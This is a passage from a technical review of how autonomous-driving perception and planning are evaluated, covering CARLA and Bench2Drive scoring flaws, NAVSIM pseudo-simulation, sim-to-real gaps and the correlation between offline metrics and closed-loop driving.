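The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. A single collision with a vehicle therefore gives a penalty of 1/1.7, or 0.59, close to the value for route A. The car on route A might have failed to detect a vehicle and hit it, while the car on route B might have stopped for an object that wasn't there and never moved again. In that case, the route with the crash would get the higher score. Anyone using the Driving Score to compare detectors also needs the separate list of infractions.

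The formula also affects how entrants design their cars. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* describes the previous penalty, which multiplied the score by a fixed factor for each infraction. Suppose the factor for a collision is 0.6, and a car collides at the end of each fifth of the route except the last. If it stops just before the second collision, it scores 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 points. If it finishes, it scores 0.6⁴, or about 13 points.

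CARLA changed its scoring formula in March 2025 because entrants had found they could score higher by ending a run early. Under the new formula, the same car scores 24 points for stopping and 26 for finishing. Stopping early can still sometimes score higher. For example, a car that has completed 90% of a route without an infraction has 90 points, but would finish with 59 if it hit a vehicle on the way.

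### Bench2Drive

CARLA's long routes of 7 to 10 km are hard to complete without errors, as *AdaWM* (2025) notes, so a low score doesn't indicate which situation the car handled badly. Bench2Drive, a 2024 benchmark that runs in CARLA, instead uses 220 short routes, each about 150 m long according to *Expand-and-Prune* (2026). Five routes cover each of 44 types of situation, and *BLUE* (2026) lists the five skills they test: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. The routes cover 12 towns and 23 kinds of weather.

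Bench2Drive has four metrics:

- success rate, the share of routes that the car finishes in time without a violation;
- Driving Score;
- efficiency, the car's speed compared with nearby traffic at 20 points along the route;
- comfort, which is based on acceleration, turning and jerk.

CARLA lowers the Driving Score of a car that drives too slowly, but Bench2Drive does not, according to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). On Bench2Drive, a detector whose false alarms make the car crawl may therefore reduce the car's efficiency but not its Driving Score, as long as the car finishes. *Expand-and-Prune* gives a formula for Bench2Drive's score that still uses the older, multiplicative penalty.

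220 routes are too few to compare good models precisely. If a model completes 70% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, assuming the routes are independent. Each type of situation has only five routes, so one failure changes the success rate for that type by 20 points.

### Three kinds of simulation

3D artists made CARLA's towns, which limits how closely the towns can match real streets. Newer tests start from real recordings. Some use Gaussian splatting, which represents a recorded scene as a very large number of small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs, so the simulator can render the scene from positions the original car never occupied. Others use a generative model that produces new camera video as the car moves.

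A third kind generates no new sensor data. In *NAVSIM* (2024), the model receives a real recording and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that path while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The model cannot revise its plan during the simulation.

| | Game engine | Reconstructed or generated scenes | Non-reactive simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
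| Example | CARLA | HUGSIM | NAVSIM |
| Sensor data | Rendered from hand-built 3D models | Rendered or generated from real recordings | Real recordings |
| Does traffic react? | Yes | In some simulators | No |
| New sensor data after the car moves? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main cost | Running each route step by step | Building or generating scenes, then running them | One plan per scene |

*Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) describes how HUGSIM, which reconstructs scenes with Gaussian splatting, updates the car and the surrounding traffic at every step. Although the loop is closed, HUGSIM still scores the path the model predicted instead of the path the car drove, according to a later study of Bench2Drive.

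*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduces NAVSIM v2 to test recovery from errors without running a full loop. In the first of two stages, the model plans from a real recording, and the simulation moves the car along the plan for four seconds. Other vehicles now react to the car, but pedestrians don't. In the second stage, the model plans again from each of the views that the team rendered in advance, 12 on average. These views are from points around where the human driver ended up, up to 2 m to either side and 5 m apart along the road.

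Each view gets a weight that depends on its distance d from where the model's first plan ended:

weight = exp(−d² / 0.2)

If d is in metres, a view 0.5 m away gets a weight of 0.29 and one 1 m away gets 0.007. The program rescales the weights to add up to 1, uses them to average the second-stage scores, and multiplies the result by the first-stage score. Because the weights fall so steeply, the nearest view often determines almost the whole second-stage score. With views 5 m apart along the road, the nearest one may be 2 m from where the car would have been.

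This takes about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop run in nuPlan, and all of them can run in parallel. Preparing the views takes one to two hours per scene but only has to be done once. Cao and colleagues found that the scores match closed-loop scores better than single-stage test scores do.

Cao and colleagues' scoring rules have a weakness that matters for rare events. If the human driver also broke a rule in a scene, the program ignores the model's violation. This avoids penalizing the model for going around an obstacle, but they acknowledge that it could hide real failures.

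### Do models respond to simulated images as they do to real ones?

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) defines the perception gap as the difference between what sensors record in simulation and in reality. It notes that many simulators add random noise of a constant size to readings from sensors such as GPS, although real errors are more complicated.

To measure the gap directly, Cao and colleagues gave the same driving model real and rendered images from the same positions. The model, Latent TransFuser, learned only from real data. It plans a path and also draws a map of drivable areas, walkways and vehicles. The team scored the map by its mean IoU, the overlap with the true map averaged over those classes:

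| Images | Car's position | Map, mean IoU | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | As recorded | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered | As recorded | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Rendered | Second-stage positions | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Rendering lowered map accuracy by almost a fifth but hardly affected planning. Cao and colleagues conclude that the rendered images preserve the information the planner needs. That may be enough for comparing planners, but someone testing perception would wrongly blame the model for 8.4 points of error that came from the simulator.

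The planning score fell sharply at the new positions, while the map stayed about as accurate. Part of the fall probably came from harder situations, because even PDM-Closed, a planner that receives the true objects, left the drivable area more often in the second stage. The team had also discarded scenes that rendered badly, so the gap would be larger on unfiltered recordings.

Generated images may look realistic, or score well on an image-similarity metric, and still produce different detections from real images. For this reason, *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) checks how a detector trained on real images performs on generated ones. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) describes a stricter test, which reconstructs a scene using only the front camera, renders the view from the front-left camera, and compares a detector's output on that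 rendering with its output on the real front-left image.

Hand-built graphics also leave a gap between simulated and real images. In *NeuralSRender* (2026), a detector trained on CARLA footage reached an AP of 35.1 on real photographs at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Training on a more realistic version of the same footage, made by a video model, raised the AP to 40.6. This evidence is indirect, because a simulator test does the reverse, showing simulated images to a model trained on real data.

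*Cam2Sim* (2026) compares behaviour instead of detections. It rebuilt a real drive in CARLA and found, in one urban scenario, that a camera-based driving model behaved more as it had in the real runs when Gaussian splatting supplied the images. *FlowSim* (2026) avoids the rendering problem by simulating the internal features that a driving model would compute from its sensor data. This may help test a planner, but it bypasses the part of the model that turns images into features, where many perception errors arise.

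### Faults in Bench2Drive's protocol

The code around a simulator can make its results misleading even when the simulator is realistic enough. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examined Bench2Drive by running eight published driving models on all 220 routes and logging their movements.

They first looked at comfort, where one would expect phantom objects to show up, since a car that brakes for nothing gives a rough ride without hitting anything. Bench2Drive divides each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if acceleration, jerk and turning all stay within limits. The limits come from nuPlan, but the code applies them incorrectly:

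- It assumes 10 readings a second, while CARLA records 20.
- It smooths the data over too short a period, which exaggerates jerk.
- It compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, a factor of about 57.
- It uses the turning rate where it should use the change in that rate.

As a result, almost every segment in which the car moved failed, while a stationary car passed every time. The correlation between comfort and time spent stationary was 0.97. Correcting the code lowered it only to 0.66, because a stuck car was still credited with a comfortable segment every second. The team then divided each route into 100 equal distances, so that a car had to move to earn points, and the correlation fell to 0.06.

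| Model | Time stationary | Driving Score | Original comfort | Corrected comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 48% | 46.2 | 46.0 | 37.2 |
| UniAD | 46% | 37.6 | 39.3 | 72.9 |
| SimLingo | 32% | 87.7 | 31.7 | 25.9 |
| Orion | 23% | 75.3 | 14.8 | 76.0 |
| TFv6 | 20% | 94.5 | 19.6 | 29.2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7% | 87.2 | 7.8 | 50.3 |

With the original metric, comfort and Driving Score also had a correlation of −0.73, which suggested that better driving means a rougher ride. With the corrected metric, and after adjusting for speed, the team found no sign of this trade-off, though eight models are too few to rule out a weaker one.

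The second fault affects the driving itself, because Bench2Drive's default controller can override the model's steering. The controller calculates one steering angle towards a point on the model's planned path and another towards a target point on the route. It uses the route angle when that angle is smaller or when the car is far off course. In some scenarios, this replaced the model's steering in more than half of the frames. The override can correct a drift that the model would have let grow, but it can also cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

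Only two of the eight models, UniAD and VAD, use this controller. The team tested both on Dev10, a set of ten Bench2Drive routes, along with a baseline that ignores all sensor data and drives towards the target point at a constant 5 m/s:

| Model | Driving Score, default | Model does its own steering | Target point also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensors, constant speed | 48.6 | – | – |
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 | 26.1 |
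| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 | 59.3 |

UniAD's score had come largely from the controller, and without that controller its success rate fell from 30% to zero. The last column shows the results after a third fault was also corrected. In the training data, the target point was usually about 5 m ahead of the car, but in the test it was typically 65 m ahead for UniAD and 17 m ahead for VAD. In 14% of UniAD's frames, the target point was behind the car.

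The most troubling result for anyone testing perception is that the baseline, a car with no perception, came within five points of two well-known models and completed two of the ten routes. A much better detector might therefore barely change the score on these routes. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also noticed that UniAD perceives and predicts well but that its planner makes little use of the results.

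Dev10 has only ten routes, so each one changes the success rate by ten percentage points, and the paper gives the scores without error bars. The correction to the target point was also incomplete for VAD, and the team did not check whether the other six models have the same mismatch. The paper's advice that the controller should never replace the model's steering is still easy to follow. A tester can also run a baseline without sensors to measure how much of a score a car can get just by following the route.

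### From a benchmark to another car

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, studied how published models perform on a different vehicle. They recorded 13.2 km of ordinary driving in a city centre, then adapted a planner and several detectors to the recording vehicle.

The closed-loop test used 90 events of four seconds each. In half of them, the original planner had failed in an open-loop test. A generative model produced the front camera's view as the car moved, and the planner made a new plan every 0.53 seconds. Other road users repeated their recorded movements. A run succeeded if the car did not cause a collision, leave the road, break a traffic rule or stall.

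| Planner's training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Further training to copy the local driver | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Then rewards for the whole planned path | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Or rewards for driving in generated video | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% |
| Or HA-RL, the team's method | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The planner with the best open-loop score had the most collisions, apparently because a small error compounded. The first part of each of its plans was on average 0.70 m/s faster than the car's current speed. Such an error barely affects the open-loop score, but in closed loop the car carries out the first part of each plan and then replans from its new, higher speed. Over seven or eight plans in four seconds, the car could gain about 5 m/s if nothing corrected the error.

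HA-RL keeps the recorded images during training but updates the car's own speed and position after each plan. It also rewards speed changes within the range of human driving. This removed the speed error. Each practice run took 0.9 seconds, instead of the 17 seconds needed to generate video.

The team checked the simulator in two ways. The human driver's recorded path completed all 90 events, and the planner made the same decision to go or stop on 99.0% of frames whether it received real or simulated images. Even at that rate, about 7% of the events would contain at least one disagreement if disagreements were independent.

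The improvement from 82.2% to 95.2% is about 12 events out of 90, all from a single drive. Because the team chose difficult events, neither figure is a rate for ordinary traffic. Rewarding whole paths may not always do harm. When the team repeated the experiment with 180 events from NAVSIM, the same training raised the success rate slightly, from 88.3% to 89.6%. The adapted detector runs in the real vehicle's software, but all the driving results come from simulation.

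The detectors had a more basic problem. StreamPETR, trained on nuScenes, had an mAP of only 0.041 for vehicles on the new car's five cameras, even with the correct calibration. Zhu and colleagues raised this to 0.420 without retraining it, in three steps:

1. They re-rendered the images to match the cameras used in training, which raised mAP to 0.200.
2. They corrected for the height of the cameras, which added little on this vehicle (0.207).
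3. They made the detector update its memory twice a second, as in training, instead of ten times (0.420).

The third correction contributed the most, although it did not change the cameras, the car or the scenes. A low score on a new vehicle can therefore come from how the software feeds data to the model, and a simulator that copies the original sensor set-up would not reveal this.

### Was perception to blame?

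A closed-loop crash could come from the detector, the tracker, the planner, the controller or the simulator. To find out whether perception was responsible, a tester can repeat the run with one change, replacing the detector's output with the true objects:

1. Reproduce the crash with the same starting positions, traffic settings and random seed.
2. Run it again with ground-truth objects, keeping everything after the detector the same.
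3. If the car still crashes, look for a fault outside perception. If it doesn't, perception errors contributed.
4. Put the detector's errors back one type at a time, such as missed objects, wrong positions or wrong speeds, to find out which ones bring the crash back.

The true objects given to the planner should include only those the sensors could have detected. Otherwise the planner would receive data about a pedestrian hidden behind a van, and the comparison would penalize the detector for missing someone no detector could have found. Small changes in the car's movement can also alter how traffic reacts, so one pair of runs may mislead. Repeating both runs with slightly different starting conditions gives a more reliable result.

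Zhu and colleagues made this comparison with two planners that take object lists as input. Each run lasted 16 seconds, and their ground truth contained only objects within the cameras' view. The table gives success rates, with collision rates in brackets:

| Objects given to the planner | Vehicle mAP | PDM-Closed | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | – | 89.7% (6.9%) | 56.8% (29.5%) |
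| StreamPETR, as published | 0.029 | 71.4% (25.8%) | 48.0% (38.3%) |
| StreamPETR, adapted | 0.450 | 79.9% (15.2%) | 60.7% (25.8%) |
| Sparse4D, as published | 0.346 | 79.9% (17.0%) | 56.1% (31.0%) |
| Sparse4D, adapted | 0.446 | 80.5% (15.2%) | 58.0% (27.3%) |

With the PDM-Closed planner, replacing the published StreamPETR detector's output with ground truth cut the collision rate by 18.9 percentage points, so most of the collisions with that detector depended on perception errors. The adapted StreamPETR removed more than half of that difference. But the car still succeeded in 71.4% of events with a detector that found almost nothing, which suggests that many events required little perception.

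Diffusion Planner did better with either adapted detector than with the true objects, so perfect perception does not always give a planner its best result. For example, missing a car might keep a planner from making a bad manoeuvre around it.

Overall rates can hide such cases. Suppose that out of 100 scenarios, a car crashes in 12 with its detector and in 5 with ground truth. With ground truth, the car could have avoided 9 of the original crashes but crashed in 2 other scenarios. The tester has to compare the two versions scenario by scenario to attribute individual crashes.

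A swap can also suggest that the detector is at fault when changing another part of the system would also have prevented the failure. In Tempe, either a stable, correct label or a tracker that kept the pedestrian's earlier positions might have prevented the crash.

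## Do offline scores predict how well a vehicle drives?

Closed-loop tests take days and have flaws, so developers would skip them if offline scores could predict their results. To check this, researchers test a set of models both offline and in closed loop, then calculate the correlation between the offline scores and the driving results. If the offline score measures error, a useful metric has a negative correlation with good driving. Most papers omit the minus sign, and the correlations here omit it too unless the sign matters.

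The published correlations range from 0.22 to 0.955, partly because the studies tested very different things.

### Steering errors

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 neural networks to steer a car in the CARLA simulator from camera images. The networks chose only the steering angle, while an expert program that knew the positions of all road users controlled the throttle and brakes. The offline score was the average squared difference between each network's steering and the expert's on recorded drives. The driving result was the share of 25 trips that each network completed in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather.

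The correlation between offline scores and driving performance was only 0.39. Two of the networks had similar offline errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The one that kept crashing usually did so because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A large error in one bend is enough to cause a crash, but it hardly changes the average error over hours of driving.

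The team then tried other recordings and other formulas:

| Offline score | Correlation with trips completed |
|---|---|
| Squared error, front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error, recordings with deliberate steering disturbances | 0.54 |
| Squared error, front camera and two side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error, front camera | 0.61 |
| Share of frames with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |
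| Share of frames with an error that is large relative to the correct angle | 0.64 |

The side cameras helped most, probably because their images resemble what the front camera would record if the car drifted off course. Weighting errors by speed did not help. Adding up errors over successive frames did not help either, although a lasting bias to one side is more likely to cause a crash than errors that cancel out.

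Codevilla and colleagues also checked how well offline scores work for choosing between networks. In 12 comparisons, the network with the lowest squared error drove best six times, and the network with the lowest relative error (the last row) drove best ten times. In one comparison, heavy use of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, cut the squared error from 0.0014 to 0.0007, but the network completed 19 of 25 trips instead of 23.

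*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found an even worse result for planners. On nuPlan, those that were better at predicting the human driver's path tended to drive worse. Learned planners did best in open loop, while IDM, an old rule-based planner, did best in closed loop. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan benchmark, reports the same split but warns that the simulated traffic follows rules similar to IDM's, which may have given IDM an unfair advantage.

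### Sixteen detectors in one car

These studies graded steering and planning, whereas Schreier and colleagues graded detectors. They trained eight types of lidar detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, for a total of 16 detectors. They put each into the CARLA driving system described earlier and kept the tracker, planner and controller the same. The simulator gave the system the lane and the state of the traffic lights directly.

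For each detector, they averaged the results over 36 routes and then calculated the correlations:

| Offline metric | Correlation with Driving Score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Planner displacement, average | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision adjusted for heading | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Planner displacement, last waypoint | 0.703 | 0.653 |
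| Average precision weighted by closeness | Below 0.805 | 0.955 |

Planner displacement is the distance between the waypoints that the planner chose with the detected objects and those it chose with the true objects.

These correlations are all much higher than the 0.39 for steering error. The version of NDS in this study matches boxes within 1 m and leaves out attributes. When Schreier and colleagues also removed the terms for position, size, heading and velocity errors, its correlation with the Driving Score was still 0.82. Some of NDS's small lead over average precision therefore came from matching boxes by distance instead of overlap.

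Giving nearby objects more weight made offline scores better at predicting collisions but worse at predicting the Driving Score. Schreier and colleagues suggest that this weighting favours cautious cars, which complete less of the route. The collision result is some of the best evidence for the criticality weights discussed earlier, but it supports only a simple distance weight, and only for predicting collisions.

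### Is NDS really the best predictor?

Sixteen detectors are too few to rank these metrics with confidence. The NDS correlation of 0.852 has a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.95. The interval is 0.51 to 0.93 for average precision and 0.47 to 0.92 for average planner displacement. Testing 50 detectors would narrow the NDS interval to roughly 0.75 to 0.91, but would take 150 days of processor time at three days per detector.

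Overlapping intervals don't settle whether two metrics' correlations differ, because the metrics were computed on the same detectors. If one detector had an unusually lucky set of drives, those drives would affect every correlation in the table. A proper comparison has to account for how closely the metrics agree with each other, and Williams's test is a standard way to do this for two correlations that share a variable.

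The paper does not report how strongly its metrics correlate with each other, but we can try different values for that correlation. The gap of 0.047 between NDS and average precision would be statistically significant only if the two metrics had a correlation of about 0.99. The gap between NDS and average planner displacement would require a correlation of about 0.97. Correlations this high are possible between two detection scores, but less likely between a detection score and a planner-based one.

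The results for collisions are clearer. The gap between 0.955 for closeness-weighted precision and 0.770 for average planner displacement is statistically significant no matter how closely the two metrics agree. But this calculation treats the 16 detectors as independent, and they are two versions each of eight designs. If the two versions of each design behaved almost identically, the study would effectively have eight detectors. The confidence interval around 0.852 would then run from about 0.37 to 0.97, and even the gap for collisions might be due to chance.

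### Scores from the detector's own drives

An offline benchmark normally tests every model on the same recordings. Schreier and colleagues instead recorded each detector's inputs and outputs while it was driving, and calculated the offline scores from those logs. Each detector therefore had a different test set, which depended partly on its own mistakes.

Suppose a detector reports a phantom object and the car stops behind it for a minute. At 20 frames a second, the log contains 1,200 nearly identical frames with the same false positive. The phantom lowers both the detector's precision and its Driving Score, which strengthens the correlation. In a fixed dataset, the same phantom might appear in only a few frames or not at all. The bias could also go the other way if the car stopped somewhere with few objects to detect.

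The study therefore shows that detection accuracy during a drive is closely related to how the drive turns out. It is weaker evidence that a nuScenes score would predict the outcome. Testing that directly would require scoring all 16 detectors on the same set of recordings and comparing those scores with the outcomes of separate drives.

The paper's warning about planner-centric metrics also has a narrow basis, because the team tested displacement errors but not PKL, which compares the probabilities that a planner gives to many possible positions, or TIP, which compares the utilities of its actions. Displacement doesn't account for the direction of an error. A car that drives on for 10 m when it should stop has the same displacement error as one that stops when it should drive 10 m, although the first error can cause a collision and the second only causes a delay.

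Still, the displacement metrics had an advantage because the planner used to compute them also drove the car. Even so, they did not predict driving performance better than average precision did, which is a reason to ask for driving results before trusting any planner-centric metric.

### Weighting errors by uncertainty

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) returned to models that map sensor data directly to driving. They tested 82 versions of a model called TransFuser on the same 36 CARLA routes that Schreier and colleagues used. The versions differed in their image networks, use of lidar and training time. The team created further versions by switching off 10% to 30% of the network during the test.

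The two metrics that had done well in 2018 did worse here. The correlation with the Driving Score was 0.22 for the share of frames with the wrong steering direction and 0.56 for the relative steering error. The best existing metric reached about 0.61.

The team's explanation is that most recorded driving is uneventful, so an average mainly measures performance on easy frames. Their solution is to give more weight to frames in which the model is uncertain. They run the model several times on the same frame, each time with different random parts switched off, and measure the variance of its outputs. The basic formula is

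weighted error = average over all frames of (variance^γ × error)

where γ controls how much the uncertainty matters. The full metric, called uncertainty-weighted error, adds up several errors of this kind, each multiplied by its own coefficient.

Suppose that 99 frames show an empty road and one shows a pedestrian stepping out. With γ = 1, a variance of 0.1 for each easy frame and 5 for the hard one, two models might compare as follows:

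| Model | Error on each easy frame | Error on the hard frame | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.005 |

Model A has the better plain average, but its weighted error is about five times as high.

This metric reached a correlation of 0.69. Measuring uncertainty by the disagreement between several separately trained models raised the correlation to 0.80. Applying one model's uncertainty weights to all 82 versions gave 0.67 when that model was trained for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and 0.73 when it was trained for 40. Using each model's own uncertainty therefore seems unnecessary, and the weights may work mainly by picking out difficult frames.

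The true improvement may be smaller than these figures. Aich and colleagues describe the coefficients as "optimized" but do not report testing them on policies that were left out of the optimisation. The 82 versions are also far from independent, since many are the same network at different stages of training or with different parts switched off.

The metric can give too little weight to errors on rare hazards, because a model can be confident and wrong. If a model has never encountered thick smoke and plans to drive straight into it every time, the variance will be low and the error will get little weight. Using disagreement between separate models should help, but only if at least one of them behaves differently.

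Aich and colleagues also ran trials with two small physical vehicles, the only driving results here from outside a simulator. One vehicle drove indoors past traffic lights and moving toys. The other, a converted radio-controlled car, drove outdoors on a pedestrian plaza with five turns and three people crossing. Indoors, uncertainty-weighted error correlated most strongly with all the driving measures. Outdoors, it best predicted completed trips, but the plain error in steering and throttle better predicted the Driving Score. The team has not yet repeated the trials with full-size cars.

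### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

The metrics so far compare a model's output with an expert's. NAVSIM instead simulates the planned path for four seconds and checks what would happen. Its PDM Score is

PDM Score = no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

where each term has a maximum of 1. A path that leaves the road, or causes a collision with another road user, can therefore score zero however closely it follows the human driver's path.

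*NAVSIM* reported that the PDM Score correlated more strongly with closed-loop results on nuPlan than the benchmark's older open-loop score did. The correlation was higher still when the closed-loop runs lasted 4 seconds instead of 15. In CARLA, Aich and colleagues found a lower correlation for the PDM Score than the one reported on nuPlan.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight planners that had taken both the NAVSIM and Bench2Drive tests:

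| Planner | PDM Score | Progress term | Bench2Drive Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation between NAVSIM's PDM Score and Bench2Drive's Driving Score is 0.90. This is encouraging because NAVSIM uses real recordings and Bench2Drive uses a game engine. But with eight planners, the 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Newer planners also tend to do better on every benchmark, which would produce a correlation even if NAVSIM were poor at distinguishing planners of the same generation. The Driving Score can also change by about 5 points when the same model repeats the test, which is more than the gap between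 VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt.

The progress term alone had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the Driving Score, compared with 0.45 for the collision term. The planners all scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision term, which was too narrow a range to distinguish them well.

SafeDrive is the main exception, ranking third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overly cautious driving and the resulting penalties for going too slowly. Their own data do not fit this explanation well. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two planners that overtook it on Bench2Drive. Also, according to the paper, the Bench2Drive protocol used for these scores reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it from the Driving Score.

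The paper also reports that the older open-loop metric, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, does not predict closed-loop driving. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, but the correlation calculated from its listed values is −0.14. The metric measures error, so it should correlate negatively with driving performance if it is useful. Seven planners are too few to show whether it is.

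### What did Waymo's scaling study find?

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo trained one type of model at many sizes, from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, rather than comparing unrelated planners. They used up to 447,000 hours of driving data, and training compute varied by a factor of more than 100.

Baniodeh and colleagues found that as compute increased, their models' prediction error fell along a smooth curve, and so did the number of failures in closed-loop simulation. They conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They made all the models drive about equally assertively, using a setting that controls how much weight a model gives to making progress, so a difference in driving style could not explain the result.

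The definition of failure may make the two measures agree more closely. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Since the models had learned to predict human driving, better predictions could reduce failures without making the car safer.

The study also does not test perception, because its models receive the positions, headings, speeds and sizes of road users, along with the road layout and traffic lights. It shows what happens when the planner improves, but not whether a better detector leads to better driving.

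The Waymo researchers did not test whether the relationship between open-loop and closed-loop results holds across different architectures, although Wang and colleagues write that they showed it does not. They only suggest that differences in architecture, size and training objective could explain why earlier studies had found little connection between the two.

A smaller study supports the result within one type of model. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop errors and closed-loop collisions both generally followed a power law as training data grew.

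But even when the architecture is fixed, some offline scores can fail to predict driving performance. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 versions of a planner saved late in its training, when its performance had stabilised. The overall open-loop score and its progress term were positively correlated with driving performance on Bench2Drive, but the collision and time-to-collision terms were negatively correlated. The paper suggests that the negative correlations arose because the recorded traffic could not react to the car.

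### Why do the results differ?

In the study of 16 detectors, only the detector changed and the planner always had the correct lane and traffic-light information, so most of the differences in driving had to come from detection errors. For a whole driving model, by contrast, an offline score for steering or path has to account for everything from image processing to speed control.

There are also often several acceptable ways to drive around an obstacle. A planner that passes it on the left gets a large error if the human driver passed on the right. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this among the main reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. Detection scores don't have this problem because a car's location has only one correct answer.

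*DriveHierarchy* (2026) found a similar pattern in vision-language models. Scores on its most basic open-loop tests, which check whether the models can identify what is in a scene, had a rank correlation of 0.66 with closed-loop driving. The correlation was 0.60 for tests of understanding the whole scene and 0.42 for tests of reasoning. *DriveHierarchy* concludes that basic perception is still one of the main factors limiting these models, although badly designed reasoning tests could also explain the lower correlation for reasoning.

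Even when the rest of the system stays fixed, a component's score can mislead. *Closing the Loop* (2025) tested different motion prediction models with the same planners, and Baniodeh and colleagues list it among the studies in which open-loop improvements did not carry over to closed-loop performance. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) showed that a lane detector's accuracy score doesn't necessarily indicate whether a car could follow the detected lines. It proposed estimating how far the car would drift sideways because of each frame's output.

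The correlation also depends on how much the tested models differ in quality. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.85 with driving across a mixture of good and bad detectors. If a tester keeps only detectors whose offline scores span half the original range, and driving results still vary as much among detectors with the same score, the correlation falls to 0.63. With a quarter of the range, it falls to 0.37. The metric is just as good in each case, but the detectors are more alike.

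This probably explains part of the difference between the steering and detector studies. Codevilla and colleagues excluded the half of the models with the worst offline scores before calculating each correlation. If the scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.39 in the better half would correspond to about 0.57 across all the models, and 0.65 to about 0.82. The detector study, by contrast, included half-trained detectors, and the Waymo study covered a very wide range of model sizes.

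The choice of driving score can also change the result. Codevilla and colleagues found that the distance driven between infractions correlated at only 0.44 with the average share of the route completed, so no offline metric could predict both perfectly. Hydra-NeXt scored 65.9 on the Bench2Drive routes with penalties for slow driving and 73.9 without them. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues showed that UniAD, the lowest-ranked of the eight planners, owed much of its score on ten of the Bench2Drive routes to a controller that overrode its steering. An offline score for UniAD's own plans can't be expected to predict what that controller does.

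### When is an offline score enough?

A correlation describes a whole group of models, while a developer usually has to choose between two. If offline and driving scores both follow bell curves, we can calculate how often the model with the better offline score also drives better. The gaps below are in standard deviations of the offline score:

| Gap between the two models | Correlation of 0.39 | Correlation of 0.69 | Correlation of 0.85 |
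|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 55% | 59% |
| 1 | 62% | 75% | 87% |
| 2 | 73% | 91% | 99% |

Even when offline scores have a correlation of 0.85 with driving performance, they are little better than chance at predicting which of two nearly tied detectors will lead to better driving, though they are very reliable when the detectors' scores are far apart. Offline scores are therefore useful for rejecting poor detectors and noticing when an update has made a detector much worse, provided the rest of the system stays the same, but they are not enough to choose between the top two entries on a leaderboard.

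It also helps to measure how much performance is lost by choosing the model with the best offline score. *RACE* (2026), a paper on choosing between saved versions of a robot's control model, divides this loss by the performance gap between the best and worst models to get the normalised regret. Among the eight planners above, DriveSuprim has the best PDM Score, but its Driving Score is 83.0, while SparseDriveV2 has the best Driving Score, 89.2. The regret is 6.1 divided by 43.3, or 0.14. *RACE* also checks whether the best model is among the top few by offline score. Here it is in the top two, so closed-loop tests of only those two planners would have found it.

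A developer can check how well offline scores predict driving by comparing the offline and driving scores of detectors the company has already tested in closed loop. The offline scores should all come from the same set of recordings, and each detector needs several closed-loop runs to show how much its driving score varies by chance. The developer should repeat the check for each new planner.

Offline scores are least useful for judging whether a car is safe enough to release. These studies compare averages over ordinary simulated routes or selected scenarios, and none tests whether an offline score predicts a failure that happens once in a million miles. Two detectors could have the same NDS and the same Driving Score on 36 routes even if only one can recognise a person lying beside the car.

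## How is perception tested in models that output no objects?

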